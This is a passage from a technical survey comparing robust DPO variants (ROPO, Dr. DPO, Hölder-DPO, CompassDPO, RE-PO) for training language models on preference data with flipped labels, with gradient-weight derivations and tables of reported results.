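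FA-DPO avoids such mistakes only if its logistic model is correct and the warm-up gives roughly correct preferences. Xu and colleagues say that sufficiently varied features make the flip model's parameters identifiable, but their proof also requires correct preference probabilities. PORT avoids the problem by not estimating flip probabilities. Its theory assumes they are known, and its practical weights span too narrow a range to discard a label.

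Luo and colleagues face the difficulty most directly, because their method, RW-DPO, gives every comparison its own reliability between 0 and 1. They acknowledge that these reliabilities can be adjusted to fit any labels, and they rely on most labels being correct. A penalty keeps each reliability at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label strongly enough, and training starts from a plain DPO fit that must already point in roughly the right direction. They prove that RW-DPO can then recover the direction of the preferences even if a fixed share of labels is wrong. But the proof covers only a linear model in which the typical margin grows without limit as the dataset grows, so the share of pairs with honest disagreement shrinks to zero.

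*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* estimates flip rates on held-out comparisons. This partly protects against mistaking wrong labels for correct ones, because the model hasn't memorized the held-out labels. But held-out comparisons can't show whether a consistent pattern in the labels for long responses is an error or a preference, because their labels have the same pattern.

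## Losses that down-weight suspect pairs by their shape

FA-DPO can go wrong because it has to estimate which labels are flipped. ROPO, Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO skip that estimate and change the shape of the DPO loss instead. A pair's gradient weight is how steeply its loss falls as the observed margin m rises. DPO's loss is steepest where the model's ranking contradicts the label. The replacement losses flatten out there, so a label that the model firmly contradicts loses most of its influence, and the developer doesn't need to know the flip rate. But at the usual settings of these losses, the model learns which response most people prefer, not by how much.

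### An even weight

Liang and colleagues first presented ROPO (Robust Preference Optimization) in 2024 with the loss

loss = sigmoid(−m) = 1 − p

This is the probability that the model gives to the opposite of the recorded label. The derivative of p with respect to m is p(1 − p), so the gradient weight is

p(1 − p) = sigmoid(m) · sigmoid(−m)

This weight equals DPO's weight, 1 − p, multiplied by p. Changing the sign of the margin m swaps the two factors, so the weight is the same for m and −m. It peaks at 0.25 when the margin is 0 and falls towards zero in both directions. At margins of −2.20 and 2.20 it is 0.09, whereas DPO's weight is 0.90 and 0.10 respectively.

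The fixed weight of sigmoid(m) that Qu and colleagues compared with their learned weights produces the same gradient weight and the same effect. The model always learns the more common label on a pair, and the margin grows without limit, whether the labels are clean or noisy.

### Why equal flips don't move the optimum

For any pair, the losses for the two possible labels are 1 − p and p, which add up to 1. Let T be the loss for the label the annotator meant to give. If the label flips with probability ε, the expected loss is

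(1 − ε)T + ε(1 − T) = ε + (1 − 2ε)T

Flipped labels add a constant to the loss and shrink the rest of it, which leaves the minimum in the same place as long as ε is below one half. The developer does not need to know ε. The argument also holds for a network that shares parameters across pairs, because it applies to the whole loss rather than to one margin at a time. The proof in the later version of Liang and colleagues' paper treats each pair separately and shows that, with or without flips, the best probability for a is 1 if η is above 0.5 and 0 if η is below it.

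Noise tolerance here means that this loss has the same optimum on noisy labels as on clean ones. That optimum differs from the one DPO reaches on clean labels. It gives a response that 51% of people prefer the same infinite margin as one that 99% prefer.

The guarantee also fails when unequal flip rates reverse a majority. In the earlier example with η = 0.6 and an observed share of 0.46, plain DPO ends at a margin of −0.16. ROPO's loss sends the margin to minus infinity, so the model's probability of preferring the wrong answer approaches 1. Flip rates that vary from pair to pair do less damage if all of them are below one half. Each pair's loss is then multiplied by 1 − 2ε(z), so every pair still pushes the margin in the right direction, but noisier pairs have less influence on shared parameters.

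A loss is called symmetric if loss(m) + loss(−m) is constant. Differentiating this sum shows that the slope is the same at m and −m, so every symmetric loss has an even gradient weight and the same strengths and weaknesses. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) bases its method, SymPO, on this class. It proves that asymmetric and symmetric noise are equivalent in reward modelling, which fits the earlier point that randomly assigned names average two flip rates into one. It also proves that a loss improves the language model if it is classification-calibrated, which roughly means that its minimum puts the majority's choice first. The correct order is therefore enough for some improvement, even though the strength of each preference is lost.

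### ROPO's DPO term and its filter

Liang and colleagues worried that such a cautious loss would hold the model back on clean data, so they combined it with the DPO loss. In the later version, the gradient weight is

[4α/(1 + α)²] · (1 − p)(1 + αp)

The parameter α sets how much the symmetric loss counts relative to DPO, and the fraction in front scales the weight so that its maximum is 1. With α = 14, the value preferred in the paper, a label that the model completely contradicts keeps a weight of 0.25.

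The DPO term makes the optimal margin finite again, but the loss is no longer exactly noise-tolerant. In the running example (η = 0.9, ε = 0.2) with α = 14, the pulls of the two labels are equal at a margin of 4.79 when the labels are clean and 3.33 when they are noisy. Both margins are larger than the correct value of 2.20.

ROPO alternates this training with a filtering step that drops the labels with the highest losses. Liang and colleagues derive the filter by minimizing the weighted loss jointly over the model and a weight between 0 and 1 for each label, with the total weight fixed. The solution gives a weight of 1 to the labels with the smallest losses and 0 to the rest. Among filtering rates of 10, 20 and 30%, 20% worked best on data without added flips.

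The filter can only work if flipped labels have higher losses than correct ones. Liang and colleagues calculate how far the model's probabilities may stray from their optimum before this order can fail. For DPO trained on noisy labels, the limit is

½(1 − 2ε)(P1 + P2 − 1)

where P1 and P2 are the clean probabilities of the two intended labels, one of which was flipped. If both are 0.9, the model's probabilities may be off by 0.24 at a flip rate of 0.2, but only by 0.08 at 0.4. For the symmetric loss the limit is always 0.5, because its optimal probabilities are 0 and 1.

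This advantage again comes from treating every majority as unanimous. In the running example, removing the 18 flips among the 26 labels for b would restore the clean split of 90 to 10. But all 26 have the same loss, so ranking by loss provides no cutoff at 18.

### ROPO's results in 2024 and after

In the original experiments, Liang and colleagues trained GPT-J-6B on the TL;DR summaries and Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF. Both models were small for the time. The table shows win rates against the model before preference training, as judged by the language model Qwen-Max.

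| Task and method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, DPO | 73.2% | 58.6% | 58.9% | 50.7% | 46.7% |
| TL;DR, IPO with label smoothing | 52.9% | 71.9% | 65.7% | 61.0% | 53.2% |
| TL;DR, ROPO | 82.3% | 82.2% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 71.2% |
| HH, DPO | 58.3% | 62.5% | 61.2% | 60.9% | 59.2% |
| HH, ROPO | 61.9% | 62.5% | 61.3% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

On TL;DR, ROPO has a large lead over DPO, which human judges confirmed by preferring its summary 80% of the time in 100 comparisons at 40% flips. On HH, its lead is at most 1.5 points with added flips. DPO also does better on HH with flips than without, and smoothed IPO gains 19 points on TL;DR when a tenth of the labels are flipped. Label noise can't explain either improvement, so tuning or chance must account for part of the differences in this table.

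The fixed weight in Qu and colleagues' experiments also serves as a later test of the symmetric loss. On both of their tasks, the fixed weight beat robust DPO with 20 and 30% of labels flipped and did slightly worse with 40% flipped. With Xu and colleagues' length-based flips, ROPO was only slightly more accurate than plain DPO on Golden HH at 40%, because a symmetric loss depends on finding a correct majority.

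### Dr. DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, arrive at a similar weight by a different route. Their method, Dr. DPO, computes one loss for a whole batch:

loss = −β′ log(average of p^(1/β′) over the batch)

The derivative of p^(1/β′) with respect to m is (1/β′) · p^(1/β′) · (1 − p). Dividing by the average and multiplying by β′ gives the gradient weight of one pair, up to the size of the batch:

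(1 − p) · p^(1/β′) / (average of p^(1/β′))

This is DPO's weight times a factor that compares the pair with the rest of its batch. In an example from the paper, a batch has a correct label with log p = −0.1 and a flipped label with log p = −1. At β′ = 0.1, the factors are 2.0 and almost 0, so the flipped label has almost no effect. At the default of β′ = 1, they are 1.42 and 0.58.

Wu and colleagues derive the loss from distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst case among all datasets that differ from the observed one by a limited amount. But their objective uses the dataset with the highest log-likelihood, the one the model already fits best. A true worst case would put more weight on pairs with high losses, the opposite of what helps with wrong labels. The method is better understood as training for the best case, on the assumption that pairs the model fits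 badly are untrustworthy.

At its default setting of β′ = 1, Dr. DPO's loss is −log(average of p). Minimizing this loss maximizes the average of p, as does minimizing ROPO's symmetric loss. On a given batch, the two methods therefore move the model in the same direction and differ only in step length. This makes Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 noise-tolerant in the same sense as ROPO's symmetric loss, with the same infinite margins.

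Other values of β′ behave differently. For a pair with an observed share q, the optimum when β′ is above 1 is

u = logit(q) · β′/(β′ − 1)

At β′ = 2, every margin is twice what plain DPO would give. In the running example this happens to be almost right, since the margin rises from 1.05 to 2.09 and the correct value is 2.20. On clean labels, the margin is 4.39, twice the correct value. As β′ grows, the method approaches plain DPO. β′ therefore sets how far the margins are stretched, and the right stretch depends on the flip rate, so tuning β′ implicitly involves estimating the noise. Consistent with this, the best β′ in Wu and colleagues' experiments fell as they added noise.

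They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF and measured its accuracy on the test pairs.

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 62.3% | 61.3% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Robust DPO | 64.4% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 57.1% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% |

Dr. DPO leads DPO by a steady 3 to 4 points, even on data without added flips, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a sign of errors in the original labels. Win rates against the dataset's chosen responses are harder to interpret. As added flips increased from zero to 40%, DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. No theory of label noise predicts that wrong labels improve a model, so at least one of the Dr. DPO figures probably reflects chance or the judge's preferences.

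With 40% of the labels flipped, Wu and colleagues found that Dr. DPO drifted slightly less from its starting point than DPO did (a KL divergence of 7.96 against 8.32), which suggests that greater drift does not explain its better results. Although the loss allows unlimited margins, one pass over the data evidently stops well short of the optimum. Dr. DPO has also held up in later comparisons, and it was the best baseline in five of Qu and colleagues' six settings.

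### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, ask for a property that statisticians call redescending: as a wrong label becomes more extreme, its influence on the model should fall back to zero. Their loss for one pair is

loss = −(1 + γ)p^γ + γp^(1+γ)

Differentiating both terms and collecting them gives the gradient weight

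γ(1 + γ) · p^γ · (1 − p)²

The factor p^γ sends the weight to zero for labels that the model firmly contradicts. Fujisawa and colleagues claim that no earlier method has this property, and say that the influence in Dr. DPO approaches a nonzero constant instead. That is hard to reconcile with the Dr. DPO weight that Wu and colleagues derive, in which p^(1/β′) also goes to zero. Fujisawa and colleagues also omit ROPO from their comparison, although its symmetric loss has a redescending weight too.

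At the default of γ = 2, the weight is 6p²(1 − p)², which is even in the margin. The loss is −3p² + 2p³, and its values at p and 1 − p always sum to −1. Hölder-DPO's loss is therefore also symmetric at this setting. Like ROPO's loss, it tolerates equal flips because of this symmetry, and it also discards the strength of each preference.

For smaller γ, the optimum is logit(q)/(2 − γ). At γ = 1 this equals plain DPO's optimum, which label noise still shifts, even though the weight redescends. A loss can therefore remove the influence of extreme labels without recovering the clean margins.

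The method comes from a generalization of the divergence that DPO minimizes. The exact formula has a term that sums over both possible labels, which Fujisawa and colleagues replace with an average over the recorded labels. They mention this coarse approximation as a limitation. It has a large effect, because with the full sum the optimum would be logit(q) for every γ.

The next table compares these shapes. For each loss, it lists the margin at which training ends in the running example and the gradient weight divided by its value at a margin of 0. Dividing removes constant factors, which only change the learning rate. The table omits Dr. DPO's batch average for the same reason.

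| Loss | m = −5 | m = −2.20 | m = 2.20 | Final margin, clean labels | Final margin, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.99 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| ROPO's symmetric loss; Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.36 | infinite | infinite |
| ROPO with the DPO term, α = 14 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 4.79 | 3.33 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 4.39 | 2.09 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | infinite | infinite |

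### Counting the wrong labels with Hölder-DPO

Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of wrong labels from the trained model's probabilities. If the model gives some labels a probability near 1 and the others a probability near 0, the estimate is the fraction of labels with a probability near 0. In the running example that would be 26%, because the estimate includes the 8 sincere labels for b, which look the same as the 18 flips.

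Fujisawa and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the true model gives flipped labels a negligible probability. This assumption suits pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, but if people split 60 to 40, the true model can give a flipped label a probability of 0.4.

On IMDb reviews, where a classifier decides every preference, the estimate was accurate until about 20% of the preferences were flipped, then levelled off. When 40% were flipped, it was 24% with γ = 2 and 44% with γ = 8. On HH-RLHF without added flips, the estimate was about 25%, which is in the range where it had stopped tracking the true rate. Like RLTHF's identical figure, it measures disagreement with a trained model rather than labelling error.

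As a training loss, Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward on IMDb at every noise level, over ten runs with different seeds. With 40% of labels flipped in OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, its win rate with the 8-billion-parameter Ministral was 63.1%, compared with 58.0% for DPO, 57.4% for robust DPO and 60.6% for Dr. DPO. With the 12-billion-parameter NeMo, its win rate was 2.8 points higher than Dr. DPO's.

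The most practical result is that every method improved when Fujisawa and colleagues removed the HH-RLHF pairs that the model had flagged as mislabeled and retrained on the rest. Plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. In many of the removed pairs, the prompt was harmful and both responses gave the requested information. A ranking of two bad answers may be inconsistent without being wrong, so the gain may come partly from removing uninformative comparisons.

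### CompassDPO

In ROPO and Hölder-DPO, a label's weight depends only on its own margin. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets the weight by comparison with the rest of the batch, as Dr. DPO does, and adds a way to reverse a few labels. The paper starts from the observation that, as DPO training goes on, a small part of each batch comes to supply much of the gradient while accuracy on validation pairs stalls or drops.

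CompassDPO makes two changes to each batch. After the first 30% of training, it mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for its reverse:

mixed loss = (1 − w) · loss(m) + w · loss(−m)

This loss has the same form as conservative DPO, but with w chosen for each pair. The method sets w from the recorded label's loss minus the reversed label's loss, which simplifies to −m. Only the few pairs with the most negative margins get a w above zero, and the average w over the batch can't exceed 0.3. The gradient weight becomes 1 − p − w. If w reaches 1, the method fully reverses the label, and a label with p = 0.1 gets a weight of −0.1.

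The other change applies to the highest 30% of losses in the batch. CompassDPO partially winsorizes them. Full winsorizing would replace each of these losses with the threshold, whereas CompassDPO moves each one a fraction λ of the way there. If the threshold is treated as a constant, this multiplies the pair's gradient by 1 − λ. When the labels for b on a pair are in the top 30% and those for a are not, the change adds log(1/(1 − λ)) to the final margin. In the running example, λ = 0.5 moves the margin from 1.05 to 1.74, and the exact correction would need λ = 0.68.

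CompassDPO's threshold is a percentile, so the top 30% of every batch is above it, even when the batch is clean. The method therefore also inflates margins on clean data, but only where the minority's labels reach the top of the batch.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with Pythia-2.8B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons. They used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge for win rates and a safety classifier to count unsafe responses.

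| Method | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Unsafe, no added flips | Unsafe, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 45.3% | 42.7% | 60.3% | 71.3% |
| Robust DPO | 46.5% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

CompassDPO ranks first throughout, and Dr. DPO is by far the strongest baseline. But even without added label flips, Dr. DPO already leads DPO by 13 points in win rate and 40 points in safety. Unless a large part of the original safety labels is wrong, most of that gain must come from something else, likely that Dr. DPO pushes the margin beyond its clean value. This may be desirable for safety, since few developers want a model to reproduce the minority preference for the harmful answer. A model can also score well on safety by refusing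 too much, and Liu and colleagues say that CompassDPO doesn't specifically address over-refusal.

In their ablation, capping the large losses helped considerably more than reversing labels.

### Hard pairs and wrong labels

All of these losses assume that a label with a high loss is probably wrong, but the label may be correct and the pair hard for the model. An answer with a subtle error can look better than a correct but plain one, so a careful annotator's label may contradict a model that has learned to favor polished answers. The model has the most to learn from such pairs. At a margin of −5, DPO's gradient weight is about 150 times that of ROPO's symmetric loss, so a model trained with the symmetric loss would take far longer to correct such a mistake.

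Liang and colleagues tested the idea on HH-RLHF after one epoch of training. The model contradicted flipped labels more strongly than unflipped ones, but the difference shrank as they added noise. Random flips also make the test easier than real errors would, because real errors probably cluster on pairs that are hard for both people and models.

Song and colleagues' audit of HH-RLHF allows a rough estimate of how many of the labels a model contradicts are actually faulty when no flips have been added. Their DPO model contradicted 59% of the faulty labels and 29% of the clean ones. If 15% of all labels are faulty, as in their random sample, only about a quarter of the labels the model contradicts are faulty. The arbitrator accepted the other three quarters, but a loss that relies on the margin suppresses them too. With 40% artificial flips, a much larger share of the contradicted labels would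 be faulty, so experiments with heavy added noise make these losses look safer than they are on ordinary data.

Liu and colleagues designed CompassDPO with this objection in mind, so it softens large losses instead of deleting the pairs. Their tuning runs suggest the danger is real, since performance fell when the cap was too strong, when it covered too much of the batch, and when the budget for reversing labels was too large. They attribute the last drop to pairs with negative margins that were merely difficult or nearly tied.

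*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) argues that a model may do better without the hardest preference pairs, even correctly labeled ones, because pairs beyond its capacity make it worse. It also argues that some pairs are consistently harder than others, since separate training runs learn them in much the same order. The paper reports that its method, Selective DPO, which leaves out the hardest pairs, improves win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16% over DPO. If this is right, a loss that ignores hard pairs along with mislabeled ones does no harm, and the cleaning result of Fujisawa and colleagues would make sense whether they had removed hard pairs or mislabeled ones.

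The reply is persuasive for a given model and benchmark, but it implies that the right amount of filtering depends on the model. The same paper finds that models with more capacity can handle harder pairs, so a rule tuned on a small model could discard pairs that a larger one would learn from. Capacity also offers a way to distinguish hard pairs from mislabeled ones, because better models should be able to fit correct labels on hard pairs, while wrong labels should still conflict with the labels on similar pairs.

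## What the weightings have in common and where they differ

Methods that smooth the labels, learn weights or reshape the loss all multiply the same update by a number that depends on the observed margin m. Writing these gradient weights as formulas in m shows that several of the proposals are the same method in different notation. Chowdhury and colleagues proved the relation between DPO, conservative DPO and robust DPO. The other identities below are original derivations from the published formulas.

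### One formula behind four methods

With p as the model's probability for the recorded label, let

s = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

This is the probability of the same label after allowing for flips. An importance weight is a label's clean probability divided by its noisy probability. Both are unknown, but the model's own estimates, p and s, can stand in for them. The weight is then p/s, and multiplying it by DPO's factor of 1 − p gives the gradient weight

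p(1 − p)/s

RE-PO's gradient weight is w − p, where w = (1 − ε)p/s is the probability that the label is correct. Since 1 − ε − s equals (1 − 2ε)(1 − p), RE-PO with a fixed reliability has the gradient weight

(1 − 2ε) · p(1 − p)/s

FA-DPO uses the same expression with a separate ε for each pair. Both methods follow the gradient of the exact loss for noisy data. The ideal weight for PACMR-DPO's network to learn gives (1 − ε) · p(1 − p)/s. If all pairs have the same flip rate, the factors in front change only the learning rate, so the four methods are otherwise equivalent.

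The weightings differ once ε varies. Suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time and another 65%. Before training, importance weighting gives both annotators' labels a gradient weight of 0.50, whereas RE-PO gives the first annotator's labels 0.45 and the second's 0.15. RE-PO gives zero weight to labels from an annotator who answers at random. Importance weighting still uses those labels, and although their gradients cancel on average, they make each update noisier.

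The next table compares the methods on a common scale for ε = 0.2. The model's preference matches the label at a margin of 2 and contradicts it at −2.

| Method | Gradient weight | m = 2 | m = 0 | m = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − p | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 1 − p − ε | −0.08 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Robust DPO | 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 0.45 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| Importance weights, using the model's p | p(1 − p)/s | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
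| PACMR-DPO, ideal weight | (1 − ε) · p(1 − p)/s | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| RE-PO and FA-DPO | (1 − 2ε) · p(1 − p)/s | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| ROPO's symmetric loss | p(1 − p) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 6p²(1 − p)² | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

Cao and colleagues describe RE-PO's early behaviour as a form of label smoothing. At the first update, RE-PO and conservative DPO have the same weight, 0.30. Their weights differ as soon as the margins move away from zero.

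### From plain DPO to Dr. DPO

The importance weight p/s has plain DPO and weighting by 2 · sigmoid(m) as its two limits. At ε = 0, s equals p, so every label has a weight of 1, as in plain DPO. As ε approaches one half, s approaches one half for every label, so the weight approaches 2p, which equals 2 · sigmoid(m).

| Flip rate ε | Weight p/s at m = 2 | Weight p/s at m = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
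| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 1.21 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 1.53 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.24 |

Dr. DPO, at its default of β′ = 1, weights each label by p divided by the average p in the batch. That average is 0.5 before training, so the weight starts out as 2 · sigmoid(m). The default therefore weights the labels as if half of them were wrong. The average changes later in training, but it is the same for every label in a batch, so it affects only the size of the step.

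The fixed weight that Qu and colleagues tested against PACMR-DPO is also sigmoid(m), so it should perform like Dr. DPO, and it does. On TL;DR, the two methods' win-scores differ by at most 0.013 at every noise level, and both are 1.365 with 40% of the labels flipped. On HH, they differ by 0.04 to 0.05. Because the two methods are nearly identical, the gaps on HH roughly show how much a score can vary for reasons unrelated to the weighting. In four of the six settings, PACMR-DPO's lead over the best baseline is smaller than the largest of these gaps.

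The abstract of *DPO-PRO* describes earlier losses based on distributionally robust optimization as excessively conservative. Given the equivalence, that description doesn't fit Dr. DPO at its default setting, which pushes margins past the clean optimum. DPO-PRO penalizes overconfidence where the preference signal is weak, which makes it closer to conservative DPO.

### The same optimum from opposite weights

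When the model ranks a pair opposite to its label, robust DPO gives the example more weight than DPO does, and RE-PO gives it less. At a margin of −2, the weight is 0.88 under DPO, 1.21 under robust DPO and 0.23 under RE-PO. With the correct flip rate, robust DPO and RE-PO still both end at the margin that clean labels would give.

The optimum for a pair depends on the ratio between the weights of its two possible labels. If the model favours response a over b by a margin of 2, a label for b has 7.39 times the weight of a label for a under plain DPO. Robust DPO and RE-PO both reduce this ratio to 2.68. Robust DPO adds a constant to both weights (giving 1.21 and 0.45), which raises the smaller one proportionally more, while RE-PO shrinks the larger one.

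This holds at every margin. Robust DPO's weight can also be written as (1 − s)/(1 − 2ε). Dividing RE-PO's weight by it leaves

k = (1 − 2ε)² · p(1 − p) / [s(1 − s)]

Reversing a pair's label turns p into 1 − p and s into 1 − s but leaves k unchanged, so this factor cannot change the relative weight of the two labels. At ε = 0.2, k is 0.36 at a margin of 0, 0.19 at ±2, and 0.015 at ±5.

The factor k is also the information that a noisy label carries about the margin, as a fraction of what a clean label would carry. At the clean optimum of the running example (η = 0.9, ε = 0.2), k is 0.168, or 1/5.9, so about 590 noisy labels are needed to match 100 clean ones. RE-PO thus gives each pair influence in proportion to how informative its labels are. When the model can fit the true preferences, this is the efficient choice, because maximum likelihood has the lowest variance in large samples.

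When the model can't fit the correct margin for every pair, robust DPO has an advantage, because its average loss equals the clean loss at every margin. Suppose η is 0.9 for two equally common pairs, but the model is built so that the second pair's margin is always twice the first's. The correct margin is 2.20 for both, so the model can't fit both. Clean training and robust DPO both settle at 1.43 and 2.87. RE-PO settles at 1.84 and 3.68, because it gives less influence to the pair with the larger margin.

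### Weights that confirm early mistakes

Weights based on the model's margin are all equal at the first update, because every margin is zero. What the model learns in its first, effectively unweighted steps then determines which labels get less weight.

With a known flip rate and plenty of labels for a pair, an early mistake is not permanent. RE-PO's average pull on the margin is k times the pull from clean labels. Because k is always positive, the pull is towards the clean optimum from any starting point, but it can become very weak. The next table shows the average pull back towards a in the running example when the model has wrongly come to prefer b. The pull is measured relative to its value at a margin of 0, which removes differences in learning rate.

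| Method | Pull at u = 0 | Pull at u = −2 | Pull at u = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Robust DPO | 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| RE-PO, r = 0.8 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Sigmoid weight (Dr. DPO, β′ = 1) | 1 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

DPO and robust DPO correct a mistake more strongly as it gets worse. RE-PO corrects a moderate mistake at its initial speed but takes far longer to correct a confident one. The sigmoid weight slows correction in both cases, and a single pass over the data may end before the model has corrected the mistake.

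The danger is greater if the method estimates the flip rate during training, because an estimate above one half reverses the pull. Cao and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, warning that RE-PO might assign high confidence to wrong labels and fail to remove the noise if the initial model were badly misaligned, though they did not see this happen. In DPO, however, the risk comes mainly from the first margins the model learns rather than from the initial model.

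An experiment in *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) fits this account. It trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF with two kinds of artificial noise, one of which flipped labels depending on response length. The table shows accuracy under these length-dependent flips. GAPO is the paper's own method.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
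| 20% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

At 10% noise, Dr. DPO is more than 10 points ahead of DPO. From 20% noise upward, it trails DPO, and at 40% it ranks most test pairs incorrectly. A plausible but unproven explanation is that once the model has learned the pattern in the length-dependent flips, Dr. DPO gives less weight to correct labels that contradict the pattern, while DPO gives them its largest weights. The figures have no margins of error, and DPO's own accuracy rises between 10% and 20% noise, which suggests that chance affects the results considerably.

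### What weighting cannot restore

Weights can rebalance noisy labels, but they can't recover information that the flips destroyed. In the running example, 100 noisy labels carry about as much information as 17 clean ones if η, the quantity the labels are used to estimate, is unknown. At a flip rate of 0.4, they carry as much as 1.5 clean labels. The common formula for effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, understates this loss. It gives 88 for the 100 labels with exact importance weights, but calculating those weights requires knowing η.

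No choice of weights changes these numbers, because they describe the labels themselves. A method can do better only by using additional information, such as the fluency signals in *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* or a record of who labelled what. For example, suppose that for pairs on which people split evenly, half the labels come from an annotator who is right 95% of the time and half from one who is right 65% of the time. Treating all the labels as 80% reliable preserves 36% of the information in clean labels. Using each annotator's own reliability preserves 45%, which is equivalent to a quarter more data.

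### Whether weights fade in large networks

Even correct weights can lose their effect once a network memorizes its training labels. Byrd and Lipton tried weight ratios as extreme as 256 to 1, and after enough epochs most of the weighted classifiers were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

The shape of the logistic loss explains why. For a large margin m, the loss is approximately e^(−m), and a fixed weight g turns it into

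g · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log g))

Multiplying the loss by g is therefore equivalent to shifting the margin by log g. A weight of 0.38 has the same effect as increasing the margin by 0.97, and even a ratio of 256 shifts it by only 5.5. Shifts of this size matter while margins are around 2, but a constant shift becomes negligible if the network memorizes the labels and the margins keep growing.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) studied this observation theoretically by analysing which solution gradient descent tends to choose among the many that separate the training data. According to *Thumb on the Scale*, the paper found that weights on common losses leave this final solution unchanged but can speed up convergence when the data are imbalanced. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that weights can still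 affect generalization when training stops after a finite number of steps. L2 regularization can restore the effect of the weights, but Byrd and Lipton pointed out that the strength of the weighting then depends on an unrelated setting. *Thumb on the Scale* also describes a later remedy that changes the loss itself instead of multiplying it by a weight.

These results concern weights that stay fixed during training. Weights based on the current margin can avoid the fading, but they can become high for wrong labels that the network has memorized. While the model's ranking contradicts a wrong label, p/s falls towards zero along with p, so training puts little pressure on the network to memorize the label. If the network memorizes it anyway, p approaches 1 and the weight rises to 1/(1 − ε), or 1.25 at ε = 0.2, so the method treats the wrong label as one of the most reliable in the dataset.

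No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether the effect of weights fades over successive epochs of language-model fine-tuning. Related work shows only that weights have an effect. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) compared selecting training examples with selecting and then weighting them. Weights computed from raw gradients did worse than selection alone, but weights that accounted for how the optimizer scales its updates did better. Allowing negative weights destabilized fine-tuning, which suggests caution about methods that can reverse a label's effect. *DataFlex* (2026) describes work by Sow and colleagues that improved language-model training by giving larger weights to examples with higher losses, whereas most methods for noisy preferences give such examples smaller weights.

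In Qu and colleagues' runs, the fixed sigmoid weight alone produced win-scores of 1.20 to 1.53 against plain DPO, so weights clearly matter over the one epoch they trained for. To test whether the effect fades with longer training, one could flip preference labels at a known rate, calculate exact importance weights from a trusted reward model, and compare weighted with unweighted DPO after one, two, four and eight epochs. If the theory carries over to DPO, the difference between the two models should shrink as training continues.

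### Added flips and natural errors

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from labels that researchers flipped at random. Such tests can establish little, because training plain DPO on randomly flipped labels is, on average, the same as training conservative DPO on the original labels. If each label flips with probability ε, the average DPO loss is (1 − ε) times the loss for the original label plus ε times the loss for its reverse, which is the conservative DPO loss.

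Robust DPO with the true rate of added flips exactly undoes their effect, so on average it matches plain DPO on the original data. Plain DPO's score without added flips is therefore a useful benchmark, because any method that exceeds it must be correcting errors that were already in the data or benefiting from something other than noise correction. With 30% of TL;DR labels flipped, ROPO's win rate was 78.7%, compared with 73.2% for DPO on the original labels. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, Dr. DPO's win rate with 40% flips was 61.7%, compared with 54.4% for DPO without added flips.

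The identity may also explain why a little added noise sometimes improves a model. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) reports that performance rose as noise was injected, and suggests that the noise acted as a regularizer by discouraging the model from fitting spurious patterns. Label smoothing is a regularizer, and random flips are a noisy way of applying it. If flips can help plain DPO, its score at a given noise level doesn't reliably measure the harm they cause.

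A method that works by correcting flipped labels should gain little over DPO on clean labels and more as noise increases. The next table shows the gain in percentage points with the original labels and after adding flips.

| Method and test | Gain, original labels | Gain, added flips | Share flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO, HH accuracy | 0.7 | 1.9 | 40% |
| Dr. DPO, HH accuracy | 2.6 | 3.6 | 40% |
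| Dr. DPO, PKU-SafeRLHF win rate | 13.2 | 11.1 | 30% |
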